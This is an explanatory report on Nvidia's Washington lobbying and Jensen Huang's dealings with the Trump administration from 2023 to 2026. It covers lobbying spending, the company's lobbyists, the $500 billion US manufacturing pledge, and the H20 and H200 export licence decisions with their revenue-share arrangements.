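# Nvidia's lobbying in Washington and Jensen Huang's ties to the Trump administration

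## How Nvidia's federal lobbying grew, 2023 to 2026

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs computer chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, co-founded it in 1993 to make graphics processors for video games. These processors turned out to suit the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence, and AI now accounts for nearly all of the company's sales. In the third quarter of its fiscal year 2027, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres.

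The US government uses export controls to decide which of those chips may leave the country. These rules forbid the sale of a product to certain buyers abroad unless the seller obtains a licence. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides licence applications and pursues violations. The controls have kept Nvidia's most advanced AI chips out of China since September 2022, according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration* (2025). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped chip exports to most of them.

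Much of the later argument is about the H20, the H200 and Blackwell. The H20 is a weak AI chip that Nvidia designed to stay within earlier US limits on sales to China. The H200 is much stronger, and the government has allowed its sale to vetted Chinese buyers since December 2025. Those approvals did not extend to Blackwell, the generation after the H200, so it stayed off limits to China.

The 2022 controls caught Nvidia off guard, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). The article also reports that in 2025 licence approvals stopped, specialists left the Commerce Department, and tens of thousands of applications were left waiting. Unexpected controls and licensing delays give a chipmaker reason to want people in Washington.

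### What a lobbying disclosure counts

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires organisations that lobby the federal government beyond a small threshold to file a report every quarter. The report lists the lobbyists, the subjects they lobbied on, the chambers or agencies they contacted, and a sum of money. A company with in-house lobbyists reports its lobbying expenses, while each outside firm it hires files separately and reports its income from that client. The company's figure should already include what it pays those firms, so adding the two counts some money twice.

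Nvidia's reported spending also depends on which definition of lobbying it uses. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia (2026) used "method C", which applies the tax code's definition. That definition includes work on state legislation, but for regulations and licences it covers only contacts with the White House and the most senior department officials. The total therefore need not include the cost of discussing a licence with a mid-level BIS official.

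### A jump in 2025, then a plateau

Nvidia's current lobbying effort dates from December 2022, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Issue One is critical of the industry, but its figures come from lobbying filings. By its count, Nvidia spent $6.19 million on lobbying from December 2022 through the end of 2025. That total includes $640,000 in 2024 and $4.95 million in 2025, which leaves $600,000 for December 2022 and all of 2023.

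The 2024 figure of $640,000 appears to cover only outside firms. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* (2025) reported that Nvidia paid two firms $80,000 each in the first quarter of 2024, and four quarters at that rate total exactly $640,000. Nvidia's record as a filer on its own behalf took effect only on 31 March 2025. The jump that followed therefore reflects Nvidia building its own lobbying team as well as spending more.

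*NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) puts Nvidia's 2025 lobbying spending at $4.97 million, which differs from Issue One's total by $20,000. The fourth-quarter filing appears to explain the difference, because the data service Quiver Quantitative has one entry for $1.44 million and another, apparently an amended version, for $1.46 million. Legis1, a legislative news service, puts the third quarter at $1.9 million. Subtracting that and the $1.46 million from $4.97 million leaves about $1.61 million for the first half of the year. Wccftech gives a figure close to $1 million for the first quarter, so the second comes to roughly $0.6 million, which is consistent with Legis1's remark that Nvidia tripled its spending in the third quarter.

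| Period | Nvidia's reported spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to December 2023 | $600,000 | By subtraction |
| 2024 | $640,000 | Apparently outside firms only |
| 2025, first quarter | Close to $1 million | Nvidia's own report |
| 2025, second quarter | About $0.6 million | By subtraction |
| 2025, third quarter | $1.9 million | Nvidia's own report |
| 2025, fourth quarter | $1.46 million | Nvidia's own report, apparently amended |
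| 2025, full year | $4.97 million | Sum of the four quarters |
| 2026, first quarter | $1.29 million | Nvidia's own report |
| 2026, second quarter | $1.25 million | Nvidia's own report |

Either version of the 2025 total is nearly eight times the 2024 figure. Nearly all of the growth came in 2025. Quarterly spending peaked between July and September of that year, then slipped in each of the next three quarters. The $2.54 million for the first half of 2026 is close to half of the 2025 total.

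Nvidia's lobbying spending may have risen again since. The news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the second. That growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports for that quarter total $4.42 million. POGO seems to have added the outside firms' reports, so its figure is not comparable with the ones above.

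### Small beside its peers, and smaller beside its revenue

| Company | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $5.99 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | $2.69 million |
| Nvidia | $4.97 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.2 million |

The annual figures for Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI come from Issue One. Anthropic's figures, and the quarterly figures for the other four companies, come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), which rounds Anthropic's quarter to nearly $2 million. The numbers also vary with the counting method. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) puts Microsoft's spending for the same quarter at about $3 million, though its Nvidia figure matches the other sources.

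Anthropic outspent Nvidia on lobbying in the spring of 2026, but OpenAI spent $1.2 million, which was $50,000 less than Nvidia. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) is therefore true only of the two companies combined. Nvidia came closest to the established giants in the third quarter of 2025, when it spent $1.9 million. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported $2 million for Microsoft that quarter.

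In July 2025, Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* reported that Nvidia was securing major wins in Washington while spending less than other tech giants. Nvidia spent roughly $0.6 million from April to June, about as much as OpenAI's for-profit arm ($620,000) and well below Anthropic ($910,000). These figures suggest that spending alone doesn't explain why Nvidia did better than the two start-ups. The lobbying budget is also a poor guide to what was at stake for Nvidia, which takes in $1.25 million about every minute and a half at its latest rate of sales.

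### The lobbyists and their former employers

Nvidia's report for the first quarter of 2026 names five in-house lobbyists. Ned Finkle, the vice president for external affairs, lists no earlier government post. The other four come in equal numbers from Republican and Democratic offices:

- Stewart Barber worked at the Office of the US Trade Representative from 2017 to 2019 and then in the White House until January 2021, all under Trump.
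- Zachary Isakowitz held several posts at the Treasury during Trump's first term. From 2021 to 2023 he was legislative director to Michael McCaul, who in that last year chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls.
- David Shahoulian was an assistant secretary of homeland security in 2021, and before that a chief counsel on the House Judiciary Committee under the Democrat Zoe Lofgren.
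- Flynn Rico-Johnson advised a member of the Federal Communications Commission until June 2025, after several years with the Democratic congresswoman Doris Matsui. Given that date, he cannot have been on the team when Nvidia first registered in March.

Nvidia also pays outside lobbying firms. One of them, BGR Government Affairs (2026), reported $120,000 from Nvidia for the last quarter of 2025, under a client record that took effect on 14 August 2025. Two of its five lobbyists on the account, Dan Greenwood and Joseph Lai, had handled a president's relations with Congress. Lai and a third, Erskine Wells, had worked for Senator Roger Wicker, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's version of the annual defence authorisation act (NDAA). Members of Congress often attach chip export provisions to that act. BGR reported lobbying only the House and the Senate, while Nvidia's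 own staff lobbied Congress as well as the Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Defense departments, the National Security Council and other White House offices.

Congress.wiki's *NVIDIA Corporation* lists another firm, the Nickles Group, with $320,000 over four filings. Scott (2026), in *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Builds Lobbying Army*, names Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, a bipartisan lobbying firm, and Joshua A. Levy, a lawyer who specialises in congressional investigations. Nvidia had hired BGR more than a year before the inquiries of late 2026, so Scott cannot be right that the whole operation was a hurried response to them.

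### From factory subsidies to named bills

The subjects in the filings changed along with the staff. In early 2024 the two outside firms reported work on semiconductor trade, AI policy, wireless communications and the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. By the first quarter of 2026 Nvidia's own report listed bills aimed at its exports. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to countries such as China and Russia. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who rent computing power over the internet. The report also listed the NDAA for fiscal 2027 and amendments to BIS regulations.

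Lobbying filings list subjects but almost never positions, so they cannot establish what Nvidia's lobbyists asked for. They also do not break down spending by subject. Because Nvidia also reported lobbying on energy, competition policy, workforce training and quantum computing, the filings do not support attributing the whole $4.97 million to lobbying on chip sales to China.

### Tim Teter and the trade association

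Timothy Teter, Nvidia's executive vice president, general counsel and secretary, oversees the government affairs team from the California headquarters, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Legal Chief's Compensation Fell to $14.3 Million in 2025* (2026) reports that he received $14.3 million in 2025, mostly in stock, and held 2.7 million Nvidia shares in March 2026.

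Accounts differ on whether Teter also oversaw compliance with export controls. According to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks, Huang told members of Congress in December 2026 that Teter was really in charge of it, and Teter told them the next day that he was not. *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026) reports Meeks's account of the closed-door interviews.

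Teter is not among the five lobbyists named in Nvidia's report. Yet three unnamed sources told CBS News, in *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (December 2026), that he spoke with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. The report can omit someone with such frequent contact because the law requires a company to name an employee as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of that person's work for the company over three months, and a general counsel has many other duties.

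CBS News also reported that Teter helped run a "nearly $10.5 million" lobbying effort to preserve chip sales to China, and that he helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chipmakers' trade group, where he has long sat on the board. The association itself spent far less on lobbying, a record $1.8 million in 2025, including $250,000 for outside firms, according to *Brian Mast: $10.5 million lobbying push for China chip sales* (Turner, 2026), which retells the CBS report.

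The larger sum, $10.5 million, appears to include Nvidia's own spending. If it covers only 2025, Nvidia's $4.97 million and the association's $1.8 million account for all but about $3.7 million, which Pritchard could not trace in the filings. If it also covers the first half of 2026, the $2.54 million Nvidia spent in those months would account for much of the remainder. The filings do not show which period is correct. In either case, adding the $10.5 million to Nvidia's total would count the company's spending twice.

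The evidence on how far Teter steered the association is testimony. One former SIA official, speaking anonymously, said that Teter co-opted the group to lobby against stricter controls. A former official of another industry group, also speaking anonymously, called him an "aggressive attack dog". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said on the record that the association had been a vocal advocate of looser controls. His statement supports the account of the association's position, but doesn't show that Teter was responsible for it. Other chipmakers on the association's board also sell to China.

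### Money outside the filings

*Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying* (Lee, August 2026) reported that Nvidia had set up a federal political action committee, a fund through which a company's employees and shareholders can give to candidates. Such donations appear in Federal Election Commission records, not in lobbying totals.

Nvidia's reported lobbying spending also excludes charitable gifts. The company gave money to the Trust for the National Mall, the charity that collects private donations for the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked about the gift, Finkle, signing as vice president for external affairs, replied that it was voluntary and "a purely charitable contribution" to a nonpartisan trust. He is also one of Nvidia's five registered lobbyists and the contact named on its lobbying reports.

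## January to April 2025: first meetings, the $500 billion pledge and the break-up Trump considered

Nvidia's registration to lobby on its own behalf took effect on 31 March 2025. Huang had already met President Trump once, and four days later he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida.

### The first meeting

Trump and Huang first met on 31 January 2025, at the White House. Huang had skipped the inauguration, which Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos attended, for a long-planned trip to Asia. Lai, Hawkins and Wingrove (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Huang meets Trump at White House on Friday*, reported that the meeting had been planned for several weeks and was meant to discuss AI policy.

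The meeting came at the end of a bad week for Nvidia. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had released R1, a model that seemed to rival American chatbots at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia's shares fell 16% in five days as investors wondered whether AI would need so many expensive chips. US officials had also begun looking into whether DeepSeek had bought banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Some officials wanted to extend export controls to weaker chips such as the H20.

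Nvidia also faced the threat of tariffs. It designs its chips but relies on overseas partners to make them, so a tariff on imported semiconductors would hurt it badly. Trump called the meeting a good one, then told reporters that "eventually we're going to put tariffs on chips". When they asked about tighter export limits, he talked about tariffs again. Nvidia's spokesperson said only that the two men had discussed semiconductors and AI policy, and neither side announced a concession.

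### The dinner, the reported pause and the licence requirement

In February Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the H20. By early April people in the chip industry widely expected them. On Friday 4 April Huang attended the Mar-a-Lago dinner, where a seat cost $1 million. Five days later Feng and Allyn (2025), in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, reported that the White House had put the planned limits on hold, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the plan. Both said the controls had been in the works for months and were ready to take effect that week. One said the change came after Nvidia promised new investment in American AI data centres.

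Feng and Allyn could not establish whether Huang spoke to Trump that evening, and they do not report who paid for his seat. A third unnamed source gave a different reason for the delay, saying BIS was short of staff.

Any pause was very short. On 9 April, the day that story appeared, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia disclosed both notices on 15 April, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Exports were still legal with a licence, but nobody knew whether the government would grant any. Fortune (2025) reported that the rule also covered the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

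Nvidia at first expected a charge of $5.5 billion. In its quarterly results on 28 May, Nvidia (2025) reported a final charge of $4.5 billion for excess H20 stock and supplies it had committed to buy. It also said it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next. The charge is a cost and the other two figures are revenue, so they should not be added together as a single loss. H20 sales before the rule took effect were $4.6 billion that quarter, about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue. Total revenue rose 69% from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion.

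### What Nvidia pledged

On 14 April, the day the government told Nvidia that the H20 requirement was indefinite, Nvidia announced a plan to "produce up to half a trillion dollars of AI infrastructure" at American sites within four years. Under that wording, $500 billion is a maximum and there is no minimum.

The word "produce" matters even more, because the $500 billion is the value of the goods that will come out of the factories, not money Nvidia has undertaken to spend. Nvidia's customers will pay for most of those goods. Huang has said that one of the company's current AI systems is priced at $4 million, and 125,000 of those would come to $500 billion. Nvidia spent $1.2 billion worldwide on property, equipment and intangible assets in the quarter of the announcement. Four years at that rate would come to about $20 billion.

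Most of the factories belong to Nvidia's partners. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, makes them in Phoenix, Arizona. Amkor and SPIL were to package and test them, also in Arizona. Two Taiwanese contract manufacturers, Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in the Dallas area, were to assemble the finished computers and ramp up mass production in 12 to 15 months.

These partners are also paying much of the building cost. Wistron's American subsidiary is paying about $760 million for its Texas site, according to The Real Deal's *Wistron boosts booming AllianceTexas with $761M supercomputer plants* (2025). Wang's *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion* (2026) covers commitments by eight Taiwanese electronics makers since January 2024. The $2.9 billion total is less than 1% of the $500 billion pledge.

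Nvidia has since put in some money of its own. Reuters' *Nvidia, Amkor strike $1.5 billion chip packaging deal* (2026) describes a multi-year agreement under which Nvidia pays Amkor in advance to help it expand its American plants. *Nvidia's Huang pledges AI will boost manufacturing jobs* (Boak, 2026) reports that Nvidia also has a $2 billion partnership with Coherent, which is building a factory for laser materials in Sherman, Texas.

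Some of what Nvidia announced was already under way. By its own account, TSMC had started making Blackwell chips in Phoenix. In July 2024, under Biden, Amkor had signed preliminary terms for a federal subsidy for its Arizona plant, according to NIST, the Commerce Department agency that housed the CHIPS Act programme.

The pledge was still ambitious for its time. Spread evenly over four years, $500 billion is about $31 billion a quarter, equal to 80% of Nvidia's data centre sales in the quarter when Huang made it. Those sales have since grown to $107.6 billion a quarter, so the same output would now equal 29% of them.

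The White House claimed the announcement as its own success the same day. Its *TRUMP EFFECT* (2025) dropped the words "up to" from Nvidia's figure and listed it alongside investments by Apple, TSMC and a group led by OpenAI, in a passage about "trillions of dollars in new investments". Trump then promised on social media to speed up permits for Nvidia and every other company making such commitments, according to Grant's *NVIDIA Comes Home with "Made in the USA" Supercomputer*.

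### What stood by late 2026

| Site | Plan in April 2025 | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix | Blackwell chips, production already started | Volume production since October 2025 |
| Wistron, Fort Worth | Mass production by mid-2026 | Open since July 2026 and producing in volume |
| Foxconn, Houston | Mass production by mid-2026 | Factory still under construction in August 2026 |
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | Packaging and testing, no date | Production due in early 2028 |

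TSMC produced its first Blackwell wafer in the United States, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, in October 2025. Nvidia's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* quotes Huang at the ceremony marking it, crediting "the vision of President Trump of reindustrialization".

Wistron's plant opened on 21 July 2026, roughly on time, about 15 months after the pledge. It makes the GB300, a board that combines Nvidia's processors. Lee (2026, *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant*) called it the first US mass-production plant among Nvidia's contract manufacturers. Stanciuc (2026, *Nvidia supplier Wistron opens $700m Texas factory to build Grace Blackwell superchips*) counted it among the more concrete results of the pledge. According to Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth*, the site had created over 500 jobs and would have 1,000 by the end of the year. IT之家's *英伟达联合供应链伙伴扩大美国制造* (2026)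 reported that the company's figure was still "over 500" on 1 December.

The plant accounts for 5% of Nvidia's output, according to TrendForce's *Wistron Produces First U.S.-Made GB300 Baseboard*. Even counting the full price of the systems that use the plant's boards, 5% of Nvidia's recent data centre sales is about $5.4 billion a quarter, while the pledge requires $31 billion a quarter.

Accounts of Foxconn's progress in Houston differ. Reuters' *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (2025) described a plant that was already producing servers for Nvidia, but in August 2026 Nvidia wrote on its progress page that Foxconn "is building" its factory there. The next product due from Houston is a line of containers with Nvidia's systems pre-installed, which should ship in early 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's $500 Billion US Manufacturing Push and What It Means*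 (2026).

Packaging, which turns bare silicon into a working part, is the weakest part of Nvidia's plan to manufacture in the United States. Amkor's packaging campus in Arizona is due to start production in early 2028, according to Rallies' *Amkor Unveils $7B Arizona Packaging Campus With 25k Wafers/Month Capacity*. Unless another American plant can package them sooner, chips made in Phoenix have to go abroad for packaging, and Nvidia's promise of computers made "entirely in the U.S." remains unmet.

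The terms of the pledge have also loosened. In April 2025, Nvidia set a deadline of four years. By July 2026, the timeframe was "over the next several years", according to Dallas Innovates' *NVIDIA, Wistron Kick Off Start of AI Supercomputer Factory in Fort Worth*, and the August progress page gives no deadline. That page also doesn't give the dollar value of the factories' output so far, so outsiders cannot measure how much of the $500 billion has been produced.

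In December 2026 Nvidia (2026) restated the plan alongside a figure of more than 300,000 manufacturing jobs. The figure is a projection of the jobs that all American data centre investment in 2026, by any company, could support. The jobs IT之家 lists for TSMC, Amkor, Corning, Lumentum and Wistron total about 13,400, and many of them are still only planned.

### Did the dinner or the pledge buy relief?

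The simplest version of the suspicion is that Huang bought a seat at a dinner, promised factories and in return got to keep selling the H20. *Trump's Nvidia deal lays bare the contradictions in America's AI policy* (Goldman, 2025) linked the reported pause to the $500 billion announcement, but Feng and Allyn's source had mentioned investment in data centres and gave no sum.

The dates don't fit a simple exchange. The government imposed the licence requirement five days after the dinner. On the day Nvidia announced its pledge, the government confirmed that the requirement was indefinite. If Nvidia had already made the promise in private, as the source suggested, the government imposed the requirement anyway.

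The dinner may still have delayed the H20 restriction by a few days, or some officials may have wanted to spare the chip and lost the argument. The administration's messages were certainly inconsistent. On 14 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, called for "strict and simple export controls" against China, after the White House had reportedly shelved one such control. The pledge may also have earned goodwill that helped Nvidia when the government reversed the H20 restriction in July, but the events of April are not evidence of that.

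Tariffs are a more convincing motive for the pledge than the H20. Trump had at first exempted semiconductors from his new import tariffs but was now moving to include them. Computers assembled in Texas would escape a tariff on imported computers, even if some of their parts did not. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia aims to build $500 billion worth of AI servers* presented the plan as an attempt to avoid those tariffs, and Goldman reported that Huang was looking for a deal to soften them. Neither article documents an agreement. Huang said American factories would help Nvidia meet demand and make its supply chain more resilient, which is compatible with wanting to avoid a tariff.

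### "We'll break this guy up"

On 23 July 2025 Trump gave a speech in Washington to launch his AI Action Plan, a set of policy proposals. Thanking the industry leaders in the audience, he called Huang "somebody that's amazing". He said he had once wanted to break Nvidia up to give it some competition, "before I learned the facts of life", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *President Trump threatened to break up Nvidia*. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighed Nvidia Breakup But Was Told It Would Be 'Hard'* (2025) quotes the phrase as "the facts here".

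According to Trump, Nvidia had 100% of the market and would be very hard to break up. He said he had asked whether "the greatest minds" could catch up if they worked together for a couple of years. An aide answered that it would take at least ten years, even if Huang ran the company "totally incompetently from now on". Trump added, "Then I got to know Jensen, and now I see why", and invited Huang to stand (Nolan, 2025, *Trump says he wanted to break up Nvidia*).

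This gets antitrust reasoning backwards, since break-ups usually target companies that competitors can't catch. The 100% figure is also an exaggeration, because AMD and others sell competing chips.

A real attempt to break up Nvidia would have had to go through the courts, and the Justice Department had reportedly opened an antitrust inquiry into the company under Biden. According to SiliconANGLE's *In AI Action Plan speech, Trump reveals he considered breaking up Nvidia* (2025), officials were reportedly studying whether Nvidia made access to its processors conditional on customers buying its other products or avoiding its rivals. They also reviewed its purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software reduces the number of processors an AI model needs, and approved the deal after Nvidia agreed to make that software open source. It is not publicly known whether the wider inquiry was still active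 when Trump spoke or is active now, and the department often closes investigations without announcing it.

Trump did not connect his story to that inquiry. He named no official who had worked on a break-up and no part of the company he would have split off. He did not date the conversation either, though his claim that he had never heard of Nvidia or Huang would place it before their meeting in January. He told the story while asking Huang to stand, and Huang seemed more impressive if Nvidia was hard to break up, so the anecdote is poor evidence that the government ever planned to break up the company.

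## May 2025 to mid-2026: chip policy in David Sacks's time at the White House

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and early PayPal executive, advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from the start of the second term. The press called him the AI czar. He was a special government employee, a part-time status limited to 130 days a year, so he could stay at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He left the post in late March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Trump appointed Huang to the council the same week.

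Sacks could not grant or refuse an export licence, because that power belongs to BIS. His influence came from his access to Trump and his view of the purpose of chip exports. Chip policy changed little when he left. BIS kept licensing Nvidia's sales to China, and months later its head was reportedly telling staff to hurry.

### The argument over selling to China

Sacks and Huang argued that the United States would win the AI race if the rest of the world built on American chips. Developers write their programs for a particular company's chips and software, and switching later is expensive. Countries that use Nvidia chips therefore tend to keep buying them, and their purchases help pay for the next generation of chips. In their view, an export ban hands those customers to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that now designs AI chips, and Huawei can use the revenue to improve its chips and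 then sell them abroad.

Huang made this case in Washington on 30 April 2025, saying that American AI technology had to spread faster and that "China is right behind us" (King and Hordern, 2025, *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*). Three weeks later in Taipei, he called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%.

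Opponents of chip sales to China base their argument on how few chips China can make. American officials estimated that Huawei would produce no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a figure the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, an imported Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Chips bought by a commercial AI laboratory can also serve the armed forces. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, as The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported.

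The disagreement is largely about whether Chinese buyers would become dependent on Nvidia. Beijing can prevent that by limiting chip imports to what its own industry cannot yet supply. China then gets the computing power, and Huawei keeps its customers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, made this objection in a policy brief, arguing that American chips were giving China time to move to its own (FDD 2026).

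### May 2025: the Diffusion Rule and the Gulf

Nvidia had attacked the AI Diffusion Rule since its publication in January 2025, and in April Huang asked the administration to change it. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. Oracle, Microsoft and governments that the rule placed in its middle tier had also objected to it.

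BIS had no replacement ready. According to FDD, the Commerce Department acknowledged in May 2026 that suspending the rule had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for over a year.

Huang was in Riyadh with Trump on the day of the announcement. Nvidia agreed to sell Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, 18,000 of its newest chips as a first instalment. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, Trump announced a vast data centre campus. Sacks helped negotiate the preliminary agreement that included the campus and could let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Supporters saw the deals as a way to bring Gulf money into American technology, while critics feared that Chinese companies would end up with the chips or remote access to them.

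The licences came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for Humain and G42, the Emirati company behind the campus. G42's allowance was 7% of the annual figure discussed in May.

### July and August 2025: the H20 comes back at a price

After the April restriction on the H20, Huang worked to persuade Trump to reverse it. He travelled with the president, testified before Congress and courted White House officials who favoured global business, according to OODA Loop's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, a summary of a New York Times account. He met Trump on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the chip. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes this as a quiet reversal after three months.

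Lutnick publicly explained the decision by saying that the United States wanted Chinese developers hooked on American technology, which was Sacks and Huang's argument. He also tied the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which are used in cars and weapons. China dominates the supply of these magnets and had restricted their export that spring.

The promised licences were delayed. Huang saw Trump again on 6 August, and BIS began issuing them two days later, according to the Financial Times. In return, Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD accepted the same terms for its own chip. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and Huang had persuaded him to accept 15%.

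Lawyers doubted that the government could legally take the money. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars fees for considering a licence application. The administration could say that Nvidia had agreed to pay, but a company that needs a licence cannot easily refuse. It also has little reason to sue, and it is hard to see who else could. The Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi objected on other grounds, saying that export controls "aren't bargaining chips" (quoted in Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

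The arrangement brought in almost no money. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and then discouraged firms from buying the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, and 15 per cent of that is $7.5 million.

### The GAIN AI Act

Congress was meanwhile considering its own limits in the GAIN AI Act, a bill from Republican senator Jim Banks that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to countries such as China. In October 2025, the Senate included it in its version of the NDAA for fiscal 2026. Nvidia and the White House opposed the bill, which Nvidia said addressed a shortage that did not exist. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, reportedly supported it, and it would have given them priority over buyers in those countries.

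Negotiators left the provision out of the final act in December. On 3 December Huang met Trump and then, separately, Republican senators (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). He told reporters that day that Congress was wise to omit the measure and that it would have been worse than the Diffusion Rule. This was a clear win for Nvidia over companies that spend more on lobbying. It is hard to say how much Nvidia's lobbyists contributed, because a White House that opposes a provision can often get it out of a defence bill on its own.

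### December 2025: the H200

The administration was already weighing H200 sales when Huang met Trump, according to Business Chief's *Inside Jensen Huang's Meeting with Trump Amid AI Chip Debate*. On 8 December, five days after the meeting, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25%. He said he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, and that Blackwell was not included.

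A year later, Huang told House investigators that Trump had first asked for 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, that he had suggested 15%, and that "when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that". Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift" and estimated that the market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year. Wingfield's *Huang Says Trump Asked for 50% of Nvidia China Chip Sales* also reports the opening demand, but it draws on the same transcript, so it does not independently confirm Huang's account.

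Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026) says that Huang was under oath. But the House committees published the session as a transcribed interview, and witnesses in such interviews often do not swear an oath, though lying to Congress is a crime either way. Huang had an interest in presenting himself as someone who bargained with the president rather than simply receiving favours. He repeatedly told the lawmakers that he could not recall details of his dealings with the administration.

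Novaknown reports that in October 2025, while the decision on advanced chip sales was Trump's to make, someone from the White House asked Nvidia for $25 million towards the ballroom. Nvidia paid and asked not to be named. Because the request came from the side with the power to decide, the payment looks more like the result of pressure on Nvidia than an offer from the company. No public evidence shows that anyone made the approval conditional on the gift.

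BIS published its licence terms in January 2026. Applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The testing requirement also helped with the legal problem of the revenue share. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip had to enter the United States for testing before going to China. Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips that month, which let the government collect its share as an import duty, which the Constitution allows.

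Semafor reported in November 2026 that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had contested the terms with officials in January and told them that Trump wanted the licences quickly. If the report is right, Nvidia was using the president's wishes to argue against conditions set by his own Commerce Department.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, asked the Commerce Department to explain the H200 approval (Roy, 2025, *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*). A congressional letter published by Rep. Amo's office said that the H200 had six times the processing power that export rules had allowed, and cited projections that China could not match it before 2028.

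### From licence to delivery

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's licensing data for China. The data cover December 2025 to May 2026 and include AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Requested, Nvidia and AMD | 3.4 million |
| Licensed, Nvidia and AMD | 879,000 |
| Licensed, Nvidia H200 only | Nearly 580,000 |
| Total H200 purchases Beijing was considering in July 2026 | Possibly under 200,000 |
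| H200s reported delivered by August 2026 | About 10,000 each to ByteDance and Tencent |

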